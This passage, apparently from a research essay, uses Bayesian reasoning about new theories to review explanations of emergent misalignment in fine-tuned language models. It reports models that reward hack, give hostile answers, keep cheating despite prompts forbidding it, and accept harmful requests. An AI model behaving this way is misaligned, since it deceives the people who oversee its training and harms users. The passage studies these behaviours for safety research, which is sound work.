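The choice of α isn't entirely arbitrary, because it determines how many causes to expect. With α = 1, twenty results should involve about 3.6 causes, and with α = 1/3 they should involve about two, the number this group has found. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) estimates α in a similar way, from the number of different answers a language model has given so far, to judge whether more samples would change the majority answer.

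The last row of the table is more worrying because a group that has run 200 experiments assigns very little probability to a new cause, even if all 200 were of the same kind and could not have revealed one.

A common shortcut, used in *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (2023), creates a further problem by assigning each observation only to its most probable cause. If L and W each explained ten of the earlier results, then after E the probability is 0.77 for W and 0.19 for a new cause, so the shortcut assigns E to W. A second strange result has nearly the same odds, so the shortcut assigns it to W too. The full calculation keeps both possibilities, so evidence for a new cause can accumulate across strange results. Suppose a cause that has already produced one hostile answer has a 0.5 chance of producing another. After two hostile answers, the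 probability that at least one came from a new cause is just over half.

The same paper notes that uncertainty, like a failed prediction, can lead people to infer a new cause. It cites evidence that models that include this effect of uncertainty better explain how people divide their experience into separate events. Researchers might likewise look for a new theory when they can't say what their present ones predict, even if no result has surprised them yet.

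The modeler's earlier choices still limit what the new cause can be. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (2011) explains that each new cluster draws its properties from a distribution that the modeler chose at the start. The likelihood of 0.05 has to come from that distribution. If the distribution covers only ways of weakening refusals, every new cause will be one of those. When the calculation favors a new cause, the group has learned that E doesn't belong with the earlier results, but it still has to work out why.

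### The effect of the description

Like Weaver's surprise index, a probability threshold depends on how people group the possible results. If they split the harmless answers into 1,000 equally likely kinds, one of which is a recipe, the L–W prior gives a recipe a probability of about 0.001. Ortoleva's researcher would then reconsider her beliefs after seeing a harmless recipe.

Reconsidering would do her little harm. The character prior also divides its probability for harmless answers among 1,000 kinds, which gives the recipe a probability of 0.0008. After weighting, the L–W prior is favored by about 11 to 1, and she carries on. A group with no alternative prior has nothing to compare and would start looking for a new theory after every recipe.

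The description can also determine which prior a person adopts. *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2021) describes a coin that might land on a thick edge, on a thin edge or on one of two marked spots. A person's main belief, with a weight of 1/2, is that it will show heads or tails. The person gives a weight of 1/3 to the belief that it will land on an edge, with a 1/8 chance that the edge is the thin one, and a weight of 1/6 to the belief that it will land on a marked spot.

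If she learns only that the coin showed neither heads nor tails, the edge belief has the larger product, 1/3 against 1/6, so she adopts it and gives the thin edge a probability of 1/8. If she learns that the coin also missed the thick edge, the edge belief's product falls to 1/24 and she adopts the marked-spot belief instead. She now thinks the thin edge is impossible, although the extra information only ruled out one of the alternatives to it. Dominiak and colleagues study a stricter rule that avoids this by trying the beliefs in a fixed order and stopping at the first one that allows the news, but it applies only when the news had a probability of exactly zero.

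A group can limit false alarms as statisticians do, by deciding beforehand which results would make it switch theories. Weinstein points out that what matters is the total probability of all those results if the present theory is true. For example, the group could count only hostile answers to harmless questions. Under the L–W prior, these have a total probability of 0.0105, however finely anyone sorts the recipes.

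### Does switching make a person exploitable?

Many Bayesians object, on deeper grounds, that switching breaks dynamic consistency. A dynamically consistent person responds to news as they would have planned to beforehand. Someone who departs from Bayes' rule will accept a Dutch book, a series of bets that together guarantee a loss.

Suppose a researcher starts with the L–W prior but would give W a probability of only 0.2 after switching to the character prior. A bookmaker can exploit her with three bets.

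1. Before the experiment, she agrees to pay $95 for a ticket worth $100 if W is true, on condition that E occurs. The price is fair by her present beliefs, because E would raise W to 0.95.
2. She also pays 79 cents for a ticket worth $75 if E occurs, which is fair at a probability of 0.0105.
3. If E occurs, she switches and sells the $100 ticket back for $20, which now seems fair to her.

If E occurs, she loses $75 on the first ticket, wins $75 on the other, and is down 79 cents. If E doesn't occur, she is also down 79 cents.

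Weinstein accepts the objection but shows that the guaranteed loss is small when switches are rare. It is at most the person's initial probability of ever switching times the most they could win or lose on bets made after a switch. If the chance of switching is 5% and at most $100 is at stake afterward, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit of at most $5. In the example above, the limit is 84 cents.

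Weinstein thinks this drawback is often worth accepting. By Bayes' rule, someone who is certain that a coin is fair must still call the next flip 50–50 after 100 heads. If they allow for every possible bias, they can learn that the coin has two heads, but they will still expect 50–50 after a long run of alternating heads and tails. They could add alternation to their prior, then the next pattern, and so on. Weinstein compares putting every pattern in the prior to making a chess player choose an entire strategy before the first move.

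The remaining problem is how to keep switches rare when nobody can list in advance everything that might prompt one. In Weinstein's solution, people who begin to suspect a pattern write down which future results would make them switch, and work out how probable those results are if their present beliefs are right. These probabilities, added up over all such plans, must stay within a limit, such as 5%.

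After E, a group could plan to fine-tune 20 new models on different narrow tasks, ask each one an open question, and drop L and W if three or more give hostile answers. W now has a probability of 0.95, and under W each model has a 2% chance of giving a hostile answer. If W is true and the models are independent, the chance of three or more hostile answers is about 0.7%, which leaves 4.3 percentage points of the budget for later suspicions.

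This reply answers the charge of inconsistency well, but it doesn't show that the new beliefs will be any better than the old ones. A person who switched to nonsensical beliefs once in a hundred years would also be nearly consistent.

### What people do

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023) tested how people revise their beliefs after unforeseen events. In one experiment, 344 students watched 20 draws from an urn that contained 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190. They estimated the probability of each prize and earned money for accuracy. The experimenters then brought out a hidden urn of 15 balls with a new prize and emptied it into the original one.

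The students lowered their estimates for both old prizes by about 8 to 14 percentage points on average. But the ratio between the two estimates barely moved, with average changes between −0.04 and 0.02 across the four versions of the experiment. One version showed a tiny but statistically significant shift. This pattern matches reverse Bayesianism, which recommends keeping the ratios among old possibilities when a new one appears.

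Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 students gave estimates that added up to exactly 100%, which left nothing for a prize they hadn't seen. The experimenters had warned 193 of the students that new kinds of balls might be added, but 182 of those still gave estimates that added up to 100%. However, nobody had asked the students about unseen prizes, and it isn't irrational to describe an urn as it is now.

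In another experiment, Becker and colleagues had 174 students draw 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns, and did ask them after every draw about colors that hadn't appeared yet. The students expected new colors less and less as they went on, but about a third still expected one after 30 draws.

Constant ratios might only mean that people don't bother to rethink old beliefs. Becker (2023), in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, therefore registered a follow-up that gave people a reason to rethink them. The 241 participants drew 40 marbles from each of three urns, knowing that the mix of colors might change after a certain draw. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025), in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, report that when such a change is possible, people eventually replace their model of the old world with a completely different one.

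People therefore seem to distinguish reasonably well between an addition to the old world and a replacement for it. But the experiments made this easy, because the students saw the new balls go into the old urn or knew from which draw the mix might change. Researchers who get a result like E have to work out for themselves whether the missing theory would supplement L and W or replace them. They also have to think of the theory, whereas anyone can see a new color when it comes out of the urn.

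### The cost of searching and the cost of not searching

A threshold of 5% is arbitrary if it comes from convention. A better one would reflect what a search costs and what a missing theory costs. Let *q* be the probability that a better theory is missing, *s* the chance that a search would find it, B the benefit of finding it, and C the cost of the search. Searching is then worthwhile if

*q* × *s* × B > C

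Suppose a serious search takes three researcher-months and has a 30% chance of finding the missing theory if there is one. Without that theory, the group will waste 60 researcher-months strengthening refusals that weren't the problem. The search is worthwhile if *q* is above 3 / (0.3 × 60), or about 0.17.

In the latent-cause example, *q* was 0.048 before E and 0.19 after it. So E justifies a search, though only just, and even though the group should still think that probably nothing is missing. (This assumes that the group has already replicated E. Replication usually costs less than a search for a new theory and should come first.)

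A fruitless search can also create work after it ends, because people who look hard for a pattern often find a false one, which somebody then has to refute. If 20% of searches with nothing to find still produce a plausible false theory, and each theory takes six researcher-months to refute, the expected extra work is 0.81 × 0.2 × 6, or about one month. Subtracting that from the search's expected benefit of 3.4 months leaves about 2.4, which is less than the three months the search takes.

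But B may be much larger than wasted research time. If missing the theory meant releasing a model that refuses harmful requests but is hostile in other ways, the harm could be equivalent to 600 researcher-months or more. If B is 600, and ignoring false leads, a search is worthwhile once *q* passes 0.017, so the group should have been searching before E arrived.

Short searches also have a low threshold. An afternoon of listing alternatives might take a tenth of a researcher-month and have a 5% chance of success. With B at 60, it is worth doing whenever *q* is above 0.033, and *q* was above that from the start. Peirce, who wrote about the economics of research, similarly recommended giving priority to hypotheses that take few resources to test.

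There are also good reasons to limit how many theories a group considers. Ortoleva suggests that people use one prior at a time partly because working out each model's predictions takes effort. He also cites Gilboa and Samuelson, who found that people who consider very complex theories can overfit their data and predict worse. A group that adds a theory after every odd result will have both problems.

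### Which rules would have fired on emergent misalignment?

The results would probably have crossed Ortoleva's threshold for the AI safety researchers who rated them as highly surprising, if by that they meant a probability below 5%. The results might not have crossed it for people who expected training to generalize in odd ways and described the result only as odd generalization, because they would have considered that quite probable.

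Their next step would have depended on which other theories they had in mind. Roon apparently had a version of the persona theory to switch to, but someone with only L and W had no other theory to try.

Bayes-factor surprise would have fired for a researcher who was nearly sure of L and moved her toward W, which would have been a mistake because the insecure-code model mostly kept its refusals. It would not have fired for a researcher who was undecided between L and W.

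The latent-cause calculation gives a new cause a probability of 0.19 after one strange answer, and W is still far ahead with 0.77. The intact refusals remove that lead if they have a likelihood of 0.1 under W, 0.9 under L and 0.5 under a new cause, and if one cause must explain both observations.

| Explanation | After the strange answer | Likelihood of mostly intact refusals | After both findings |
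|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.77 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| L | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.17 |
| New cause | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.46 |

A new cause is now the most probable explanation, so even the shortcut would select it. The refusals mattered because they contradicted the main prediction of the theory that was leading after the strange answer. They were not surprising in themselves, since safety-trained models usually refuse harmful requests. With the invented figures, a search is now worth about 8 researcher-months, or 7.7 after allowing for false leads, and still takes three.

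## The theories proposed since emergent misalignment, and their tests

Researchers looked for new theories to explain emergent misalignment, and by late 2026 they had several. They already knew how the fine-tuned models had behaved, so a theory's agreement with those results is weak evidence for it. It helps to ask whether each theory is new or a more precise version of an old one, what it predicted before anyone had tested it, and whether the prediction held.

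### Fitting a result and predicting one

*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (Mortera and Thompson, 2025) explains the difference with a murder case based on a real one. Police arrest a man running from a park where somebody has stabbed a drug dealer. He says he only witnessed the killing, and that the killer was a huge Samoan man. A DNA report shows blood at the scene from an unknown person whose genetic profile is much more common among Samoans than in most other populations.

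If the man told his story before he knew about the report, the match is strong evidence that he was telling the truth. Mortera and Thompson put the chance that a guilty man would happen to blame a Samoan at 5%, and the chance that a witness who really saw one would say so at 100%, a ratio of 20 to 1. If he had read the report first, they assume that a guilty man would certainly tell the same story, so the ratio is 1 to 1 and the story isn't evidence either way.

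The same reasoning applies to theories of training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten proposed explanations of emergent misalignment is right. All of them fit the original experiments, because nobody would publish one that didn't, so each still has a 10% chance of being right. One of them then makes a new prediction, which has a 90% chance of holding if the theory is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. If the prediction holds, the theory's probability rises to 33%. If a second, independent prediction with the same chances also holds, it rises to 69%.

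Philosophers have argued since Whewell and Mill in the 1840s about whether it matters if a theory came before or after the evidence for it. Mill's side holds that it can't matter, because support depends only on the logical relation between theory and evidence. Bayes' rule partly supports this view, since a result has the same likelihood under a fully stated theory no matter when the theory was written. But the order is a clue to how the theory came to fit. A theory with many adjustable parts can fit almost anything, and its proposer may have adjusted it to fit a known result without noticing.

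Fitting a known result is therefore still evidence for a theory if its proposer had little room to adjust it. Nobody could tune general relativity to match Mercury's orbit, and the theorem about subliminal learning follows from ordinary facts about gradient descent. Known results also count against theories that don't fit them. According to theory W, fine-tuning also weakens refusals, but the insecure-code model's refusals stayed intact.

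New predictions can also be weak evidence for a theory. Mortera and Thompson cite the philosopher Syrjänen, who argues that bad research practices can spoil evidence gathered after a theory is proposed as easily as evidence gathered before. Anyone who predicted in 2025 that another harmful dataset would cause some misalignment took almost no risk, because nearly every theory by then implied it.

### Personas

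Three groups have developed the persona account, according to which narrow fine-tuning on harmful data shifts a model toward a malicious character from its pretraining text.

- Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. They compared models before and after fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" feature that predicts and controls emergent misalignment.
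- Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted "persona vectors". They ran a model with instructions to be evil and with instructions to be kind, then took the difference in its internal activity. Fine-tuning that moved a model along a vector also made it show more of the trait.
- Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic (2026) proposed the persona selection model, in which post-training picks out and refines one of the characters available from pretraining.

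The later work mostly refines an existing idea. Roon's reaction to the original paper shows that people already thought chatbots drew on characters from pretraining. The later work added a claim about which fine-tuning data elicit which character, and a way to look for the character inside the network.

The account fits the early results well, including the cartoonish villainy, the effect in base models, and the control in which a harmless reason for wanting insecure code removed most of the misalignment. These results were all public by early 2025, so fitting them is only weak evidence for the account, and later experiments are better tests.

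In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for persona features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Artificially strengthening a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and doing the reverse brought misaligned models almost back to normal. This shows that the features can cause misaligned answers, but not that fine-tuning works mainly through them, since there may be other ways to produce the same answers.

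Vetter and colleagues then tested where the features come from. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, as one would expect from the persona account. But fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had generated from the same content did.

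A defender can reply that a story about a villain doesn't imply that the assistant is one, whereas an answer in the assistant's own voice does. This reply is reasonable and fits the persona selection model, but it was made after the result was known. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) supports part of it. The paper used human answers to chemistry questions from Stack Overflow, to avoid training on machine-written text. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, so the text doesn't have to be machine-written, and the question-and-answer form may be what matters.

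Training on the most upvoted answers also caused some broad misalignment, though less. This is hard to explain with the persona account, because good chemistry answers shouldn't suggest a villain. It is easier to explain if any further training weakens some of a model's earlier safety training.

### Reward hacking and permission to cheat

A harder test came from reinforcement learning. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, reported that models could become broadly misaligned by learning to reward hack, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. They found this in the kind of training Anthropic uses for its products. Nobody had written villainous answers for the model to copy, but the researchers had first told it about possible cheats, through extra training documents or in the prompt, and training then rewarded it for using them.

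The researchers also tried "inoculation prompting", which meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to other kinds of misalignment.

This result is the best support so far for the idea that a model generalizes from what an action implies about whoever does it. A person who cheats is probably dishonest in other ways, unless they had permission. The security-class control had already shown this pattern with insecure code, so the idea gave a definite reason to expect that permission would work in reinforcement learning too, and that prediction could easily have failed. But a theory without personas could make the same prediction, because if the prompt already makes cheating likely, training doesn't have to change the model's general behavior as much.

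### Training a model to say what it disbelieves

According to one version of the persona account, proposed in 2025, a model infers a role from training data that contradict what it learned earlier. This version predicted that clearer contradictions would produce worse misalignment.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) generated wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. None of the content was harmful. They fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on each level and measured how strongly the original model had disbelieved the answers.

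Misalignment rose with disbelief in all four subjects, with correlations above 0.8 on the usual kind of test question. In mathematics, the rate of misaligned answers was 4% for the mildest errors and over 60% for the worst. After training, the models stated the wrong answers but still gave the true ones a higher probability in multiple-choice tests. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

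Their second experiment changed one fact at a time. For each of 12 news events, they fine-tuned the model separately on two datasets that asserted the same false outcome. The first dataset came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. The second came from a model given a detailed description of a world where the falsehood was true. The second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. It also left the model believing the falsehood more. Among models trained on the first dataset, misalignment had a correlation of 0.96 with how strongly they still believed the truth.

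So the 2025 prediction held on data that its proposer hadn't seen. It wasn't very risky, since Chen's persona-vector group had already found that training on invalid solutions to math problems made a model more evil. The first experiment also has a more mundane explanation. A model makes larger errors on answers that it strongly disbelieves, so training on them changes its weights more. Comparing the two versions of each fact weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the wording also differed.

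The same experiment showed a weakness in one proposed use of persona vectors. Chen's group had suggested scoring training data against the vectors to flag dangerous datasets before training. The false data did score higher than the true data for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But the two false versions had similar scores, although one misaligned the model more. Ordinary content filters did worse, flagging at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset.

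### The default persona

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, make the account more specific. They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears without special instructions, and that this persona influences all the others. If so, the effects of training that changes the default should spread widely, while training under a prompt that calls up a very different character should affect only that character.

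To test this they fine-tuned two models on four behaviors under 15 different system prompts, which makes 120 fine-tuned models. The behaviors were reward hacking, sycophancy, shorter reasoning and mentioning goblins. (OpenAI had found that rewarding one "nerdy" persona for metaphors about creatures made its chatbot bring up goblins elsewhere.) For each prompt they measured, before training, how far the model's internal activity was from its default state. Afterward they measured how narrowly the behavior had generalized:

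narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Results were narrower when the initial distance was larger, with average correlations of 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model. A correlation could have other causes, so the researchers also moved one prompt closer to the default. They did this by training the model to answer ordinary web text under that prompt as it would with no prompt. The effects of later training spread much further, and narrowness fell from 26 points to 5.6 for sycophancy and from 18.5 to about zero for reward hacking.

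In one comparison, a different preliminary training left the distance almost unchanged, at 0.0211 instead of 0.0221, but narrowness fell to 16.9 for sycophancy and rose to 26 for reward hacking. Distance alone can't explain these changes, so preliminary training must also affect narrowness in ways unrelated to the default persona.

This is good evidence about how prompts limit what a model learns, and the theory predicted the direction of the effect. But none of the four behaviors was writing insecure code. The experiments measured whether the same behavior appeared under other prompts, not whether training on goblins or sycophancy made the model hostile.

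### Why the general solution might win

A second group of researchers asked why training produces a generally misaligned model, when a model that misbehaved only on the training topic would also fit the data. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, they argue that the general solution is more efficient and more stable.

The first step was to show that the narrow solution exists, meaning that a model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned on general questions. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad medical advice about 60% of the time and misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time. Adding good advice on other topics to the training data didn't produce the narrow solution. Emergent misalignment still appeared when only a sixth of the data was bad, and in the mixtures where it disappeared, the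 model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

The team then added a penalty for any change in the model's answers to non-medical questions, measured by relative entropy. The penalized model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The team could now compare the two solutions in three ways.

1. **Efficiency.** They scaled each solution's change in weights up and down, and recorded the loss, meaning how badly the model predicts the training answers. The general solution reached a lower loss, typically with a smaller change.
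2. **Stability.** They mixed random noise into the change, replacing *x* with √(1 − ε²)*x* + ε*y*, where *y* is noise at right angles to *x* and ε sets the amount. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every level of noise.
3. **Reversion.** They took a model that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. It became generally misaligned.

The reversion test addresses a weakness in the first two comparisons. The narrow solution came from training with an extra penalty, and any extra penalty would probably make a model fit the training data less well. In the reversion test, the penalty is removed and training still moves away from the narrow solution.

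The team has suggested that the losses differ because a narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not before it gives bad advice, and even rare mistakes raise the standard loss a lot. Suppose a general model gives every training answer a probability of 0.9. A narrow model gives 98% of the answers a probability of 0.95, but misclassifies the questions for the other 2% and gives those answers only 0.001. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.93, but its average loss is 0.98 × 0.051 + 0.02 × 6.91, or 0.19, compared with −ln 0.9, or 0.105, for the general model.

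A modern model probably doesn't misjudge even 2% of plainly medical questions. The suggestion is more plausible for borderline cases such as a pain in the jaw, and the measurements don't depend on it. A larger gap, which the team acknowledges, is that the theory assumes "be misaligned" is simple for a model to learn. Part of the team's answer is that the general solution also has more influence on how the model predicts ordinary pretraining text, but that influence depends on what the model learned in pretraining. The persona account offers an explanation of that, so the two theories complement each other more than they compete.

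The idea that training favors simple solutions is much older than emergent misalignment, and the same kind of inductive bias sent the maze network to the corner instead of the cheese. The measurements are new, but they came after the result. But the theory also implies that ordinary changes to training shouldn't be enough to find the narrow solution.

Zhang and colleagues tested one such change by fine-tuning a Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning schedules, which control how the size of the training steps varies over time. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better alignment. With only 24 test questions, they found alignment gaps of up to 19 points out of 100. With 200 or more questions, the largest gap was about 4 points, so the big gaps had been noise, and there was no sign of a better-aligned solution. This agrees with the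 theory, but the test covered only one model, one dataset and one kind of change.

### A regular pattern across models

A broader test comes from Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They fine-tuned five models from different families on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one topic, with many different training settings, and measured how often the same behavior appeared on other topics. For each pair of topics, the results fell close to a single line:

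Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.6 for β, a model that misbehaves on 50% of questions about the training topic would misbehave on 31% of questions about the new topic. If it misbehaved on 84% of questions about the training topic, it would misbehave on 54% of those about the new one.

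Mukherjee and colleagues then left out one model, fitted the line to the others, and used it to predict the omitted model's rates. For sycophancy, the predictions typically accounted for 94% of the variation. For unsafe answers they accounted for 67%, with some clear failures. When the training topic was extreme sports and the new topic was medicine, one OLMo model had a slope of 0.16, while the other four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

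Common ways of restraining training barely changed the slope for unsafe answers. In a Qwen model, the slope varied by at most 0.13 across settings for weight decay, which discourages large weights, and low-rank training, which restricts the form of the weight changes. These settings mostly moved models along the line, so models that generalized the bad behavior less had also learned less of it. This is expected if the narrow solution is hard to reach.

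But one restriction, updating only the last three layers of the network, did lower the Qwen model's slopes, by a median of 0.28. The model could then learn to give unsafe medical advice with much less effect on other topics, so narrow misalignment is not always hard to learn. The choice of layers made almost no difference for sycophancy, and no theory discussed here predicted that sycophancy and medical advice would differ in this way.

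The prediction for models left out of the fit is a more demanding test than most of the others, because the researchers could not adjust the line to those models. But it tests a regularity that several theories could explain.

### Ordinary generalization

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, published in August 2026, rejects the persona account and treats emergent misalignment as ordinary generalization, in which a model applies what it has learned most strongly to inputs that resemble its training data. The resemblance is in the model's internal representations, so the model may represent two prompts similarly even if they look unrelated to a person.

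Theory L says that fine-tuning changes only what the data cover. This theory replaces that sharp boundary with a gradual one. The idea is old, but the method for measuring the distance before fine-tuning begins is new.

The researchers used six models and four datasets in 12 combinations. For each combination they did the following.

1. They ran the original model on the prompts in the fine-tuning data and averaged its internal activity to get a central point.
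2. They ran it on 822 test prompts and measured each one's distance from that point, as 1 minus the cosine similarity.
3. They fine-tuned the model and had a judge score its answers to the test prompts for evilness, from 0 to 100.
4. They sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20 and averaged the scores in each group.

The answers were less evil for groups farther from the training data. The average rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

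That number looks stronger than it is, for two reasons. It comes from whichever layer of each network gave the best correlation, though the researchers show that many layers give a similar pattern. It also describes averages of about 20 prompts, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If the relationship is a straight line and every group has 20 prompts, the average linear correlation of −0.72 for groups corresponds to only about −0.22 for single prompts. Distance would then account for about 5% of the variation from one prompt to the next. (Some of the rest is error by the judge, whose scores had a correlation of only 0.6 with human ones.)

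The main result doesn't describe ordinary requests, because the researchers began with 2,000 real requests to chatbots and kept only the 822 to which a model instructed to be evil had given an evil answer. This was a sensible way to exclude prompts that leave no room for evil. The selection doesn't seem to have created the pattern, since the average correlation was −0.75 when they used all 2,000 requests with four models trained on insecure code.

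Open-endedness could still explain part of the apparent effect of distance from the training data. In the medical, financial and sports datasets, more open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, and Askin and colleagues found that prompts that leave more room for harmful answers get more of them after fine-tuning. The insecure-code dataset showed no link between open-endedness and distance, so it provides cleaner evidence.

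### The case against personas

The August paper also makes three arguments against general explanations such as personas. One is based on the effect of format, which caused the average drop of 52.5% mentioned earlier. The researchers rewrote bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences as code, and insecure code as advice. The advice format, which resembles the test questions, produced much more misalignment than the code format. If the misalignment came from a persona that wants to do harm, the format shouldn't matter much.

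A second argument concerns the "misalignment direction", a direction in a model's internal activity. Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues had found that this direction was nearly the same for different harmful datasets. The August paper confirms this for datasets with similar formats. In an Olmo model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. But the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04.

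Removing a direction gave an even clearer result. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. This fell to 1.3% when the researchers removed the model's own direction, but rose to 15.3% when they removed the insecure-code model's direction. This is strong evidence against the theory that a single direction causes all emergent misalignment. There could still be several bad characters, each with its own direction, but a theory that can add a character for every dataset predicts much less.

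Finally, the researchers compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to play a villain, either by an instruction to be evil or by eight examples of evil answers. If fine-tuning just gives a model an evil persona, all three kinds of model should behave alike. The table gives the correlation between distance and evilness on the unfiltered prompts.

| Method | Qwen3.5 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Olmo | Gemma | Average |
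|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 | −0.75 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil examples | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 | +0.43 |

In the Olmo model, the instruction produced the pattern as strongly as fine-tuning did, although the averages suggest that only fine-tuning produces it. The instruction's average of −0.08 comes from values ranging from −0.66 to +0.69, and four models are too few to say which of them is typical.

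Even if the difference is real, it refutes only a crude persona theory, in which the model switches character completely and in every situation. In a more careful version, such as Zhao and colleagues' default persona theory, fine-tuning makes the bad character more likely, especially in situations that resemble the training data. An instruction to be evil, by contrast, is present in every prompt, so there is no reason for its effect to fade.

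Part of the disagreement is about the definition of "broad". In an earlier discussion, Anna Soligo said that whether emergent misalignment exists depends on that definition, and that her group divides topics by meaning. A jump between topics with very different meanings may be short when measured by distance inside the model, but that doesn't make it any less important to a developer.

The distance theory also failed a test in the same paper. The researchers added a few random characters or words to the end of the eight usual questions, which barely changed their meaning. The models' evilness changed a lot, and distance didn't predict how, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12. A direction that the researchers had fitted to evilness scores on other prompts predicted it better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. The original model's representations therefore do help predict evilness, but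 not simply through distance.

### Where the theories disagree

The theories mostly address different questions. The persona account describes what kind of behavior spreads, the stability account explains why training tends to produce a general change, and the distance account predicts which prompts the change will affect. Bayes' rule requires mutually exclusive hypotheses, but these theories can be true together. A few experiments nevertheless distinguish between them.

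Distance depends only on the prompts, not on the answers. In the original controls, the requests for secure and insecure code were almost the same, so their distances from any test question should be too. Yet only the insecure code caused much misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used the same pool of questions for all five levels of wrong answers, and misalignment still ranged from 4% to over 60%. The distance account also needs to include what the model learns from the answers.

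Zhang and colleagues propose that the training answers set the direction of the change, and that the overlap between training and test prompts sets how much of it carries over. In one middle layer, this overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in how similarly the two kinds of prompt shifted, compared with 3% for random directions. In the last layer, it accounted for only 26%. Internal activity before fine-tuning also predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterward. This is a success for prediction from the original model, but it leaves at least half the variation to the training data and chance.

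The persona account does not easily explain an experiment that contained no personas. Askin and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on an artificial language in which every task had two equally valid answers. They taught the network to give the first answer everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give the second, which they labeled "misaligned", in one domain. The change spread to other domains, and it spread further for tasks the network had learned well, perhaps because the network handled those tasks the same way in every domain.

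A character can't explain this, because the artificial language has no characters. The result comes from only six tasks, but it shows that a narrow change can spread for ordinary reasons. The spread also depended on what the network learned in pretraining. On the hardest task, it rose from about 7% when a third of the pretraining examples used the second answer to about 15% when all of them did. On the easiest task, this proportion made almost no difference.

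However, the change spread much less to other tasks than to other domains. The original finding surprised people because it was a jump between tasks, from writing code to giving opinions about humanity. Ordinary generalization easily explains the spread from bad medical advice to bad financial advice, but the persona account still better explains the dinner party for Nazis.

Some apparent successes don't help distinguish between the theories. Zhao and colleagues reduced reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% with a penalty designed to preserve the model's persona. In practice, the penalty keeps the model's answers close to a reference, as measured by relative entropy. Soligo's group used nearly the same penalty to produce narrow misalignment and explained its effect without personas.

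### Goals or patterns of answers?

Nearly all of these experiments measure how often a judge marks single answers as misaligned. This doesn't show whether a model that talks like a villain has acquired a villain's aims or has only learned to talk like one.

Several findings suggest that the models learned a villain's lines without adopting a villain's aims. An aim should persist across contexts, but the models' answers become less evil as the questions become less like the training data. Adding meaningless text to the end of a question changed the average evilness score by 52 to 74 points out of 100, which would be strange if the model had a settled aim. The insecure-code model mostly refused harmful requests, although helping with them would have served a wish to do harm. Domingues and colleagues found that models with similar misalignment rates can misbehave in very different ways, which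 suggests that they don't all share the same aims. Rao and colleagues found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of emergent misalignment.

The findings on reward hacking suggest the opposite. MacDiarmid's group found that cheating could persist even under prompts that explicitly prohibited it. A model that pursues its score would behave this way, but so would one with a strong habit of cheating. Zhao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to accept every harmful request, and it still accepted 26% of them when instructed to refuse. That result doesn't show that the model wants to help criminals.

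The maze experiment, which separated two goals by moving the cheese, suggests a better test. Researchers could give a fine-tuned language model a task with many steps, very different from its training data, in which harming the user requires actions the model has never practiced and means giving up some other reward. A model with a villain's aims should sometimes take those actions, while a model that has learned only a pattern of answers should behave much as it did before fine-tuning.
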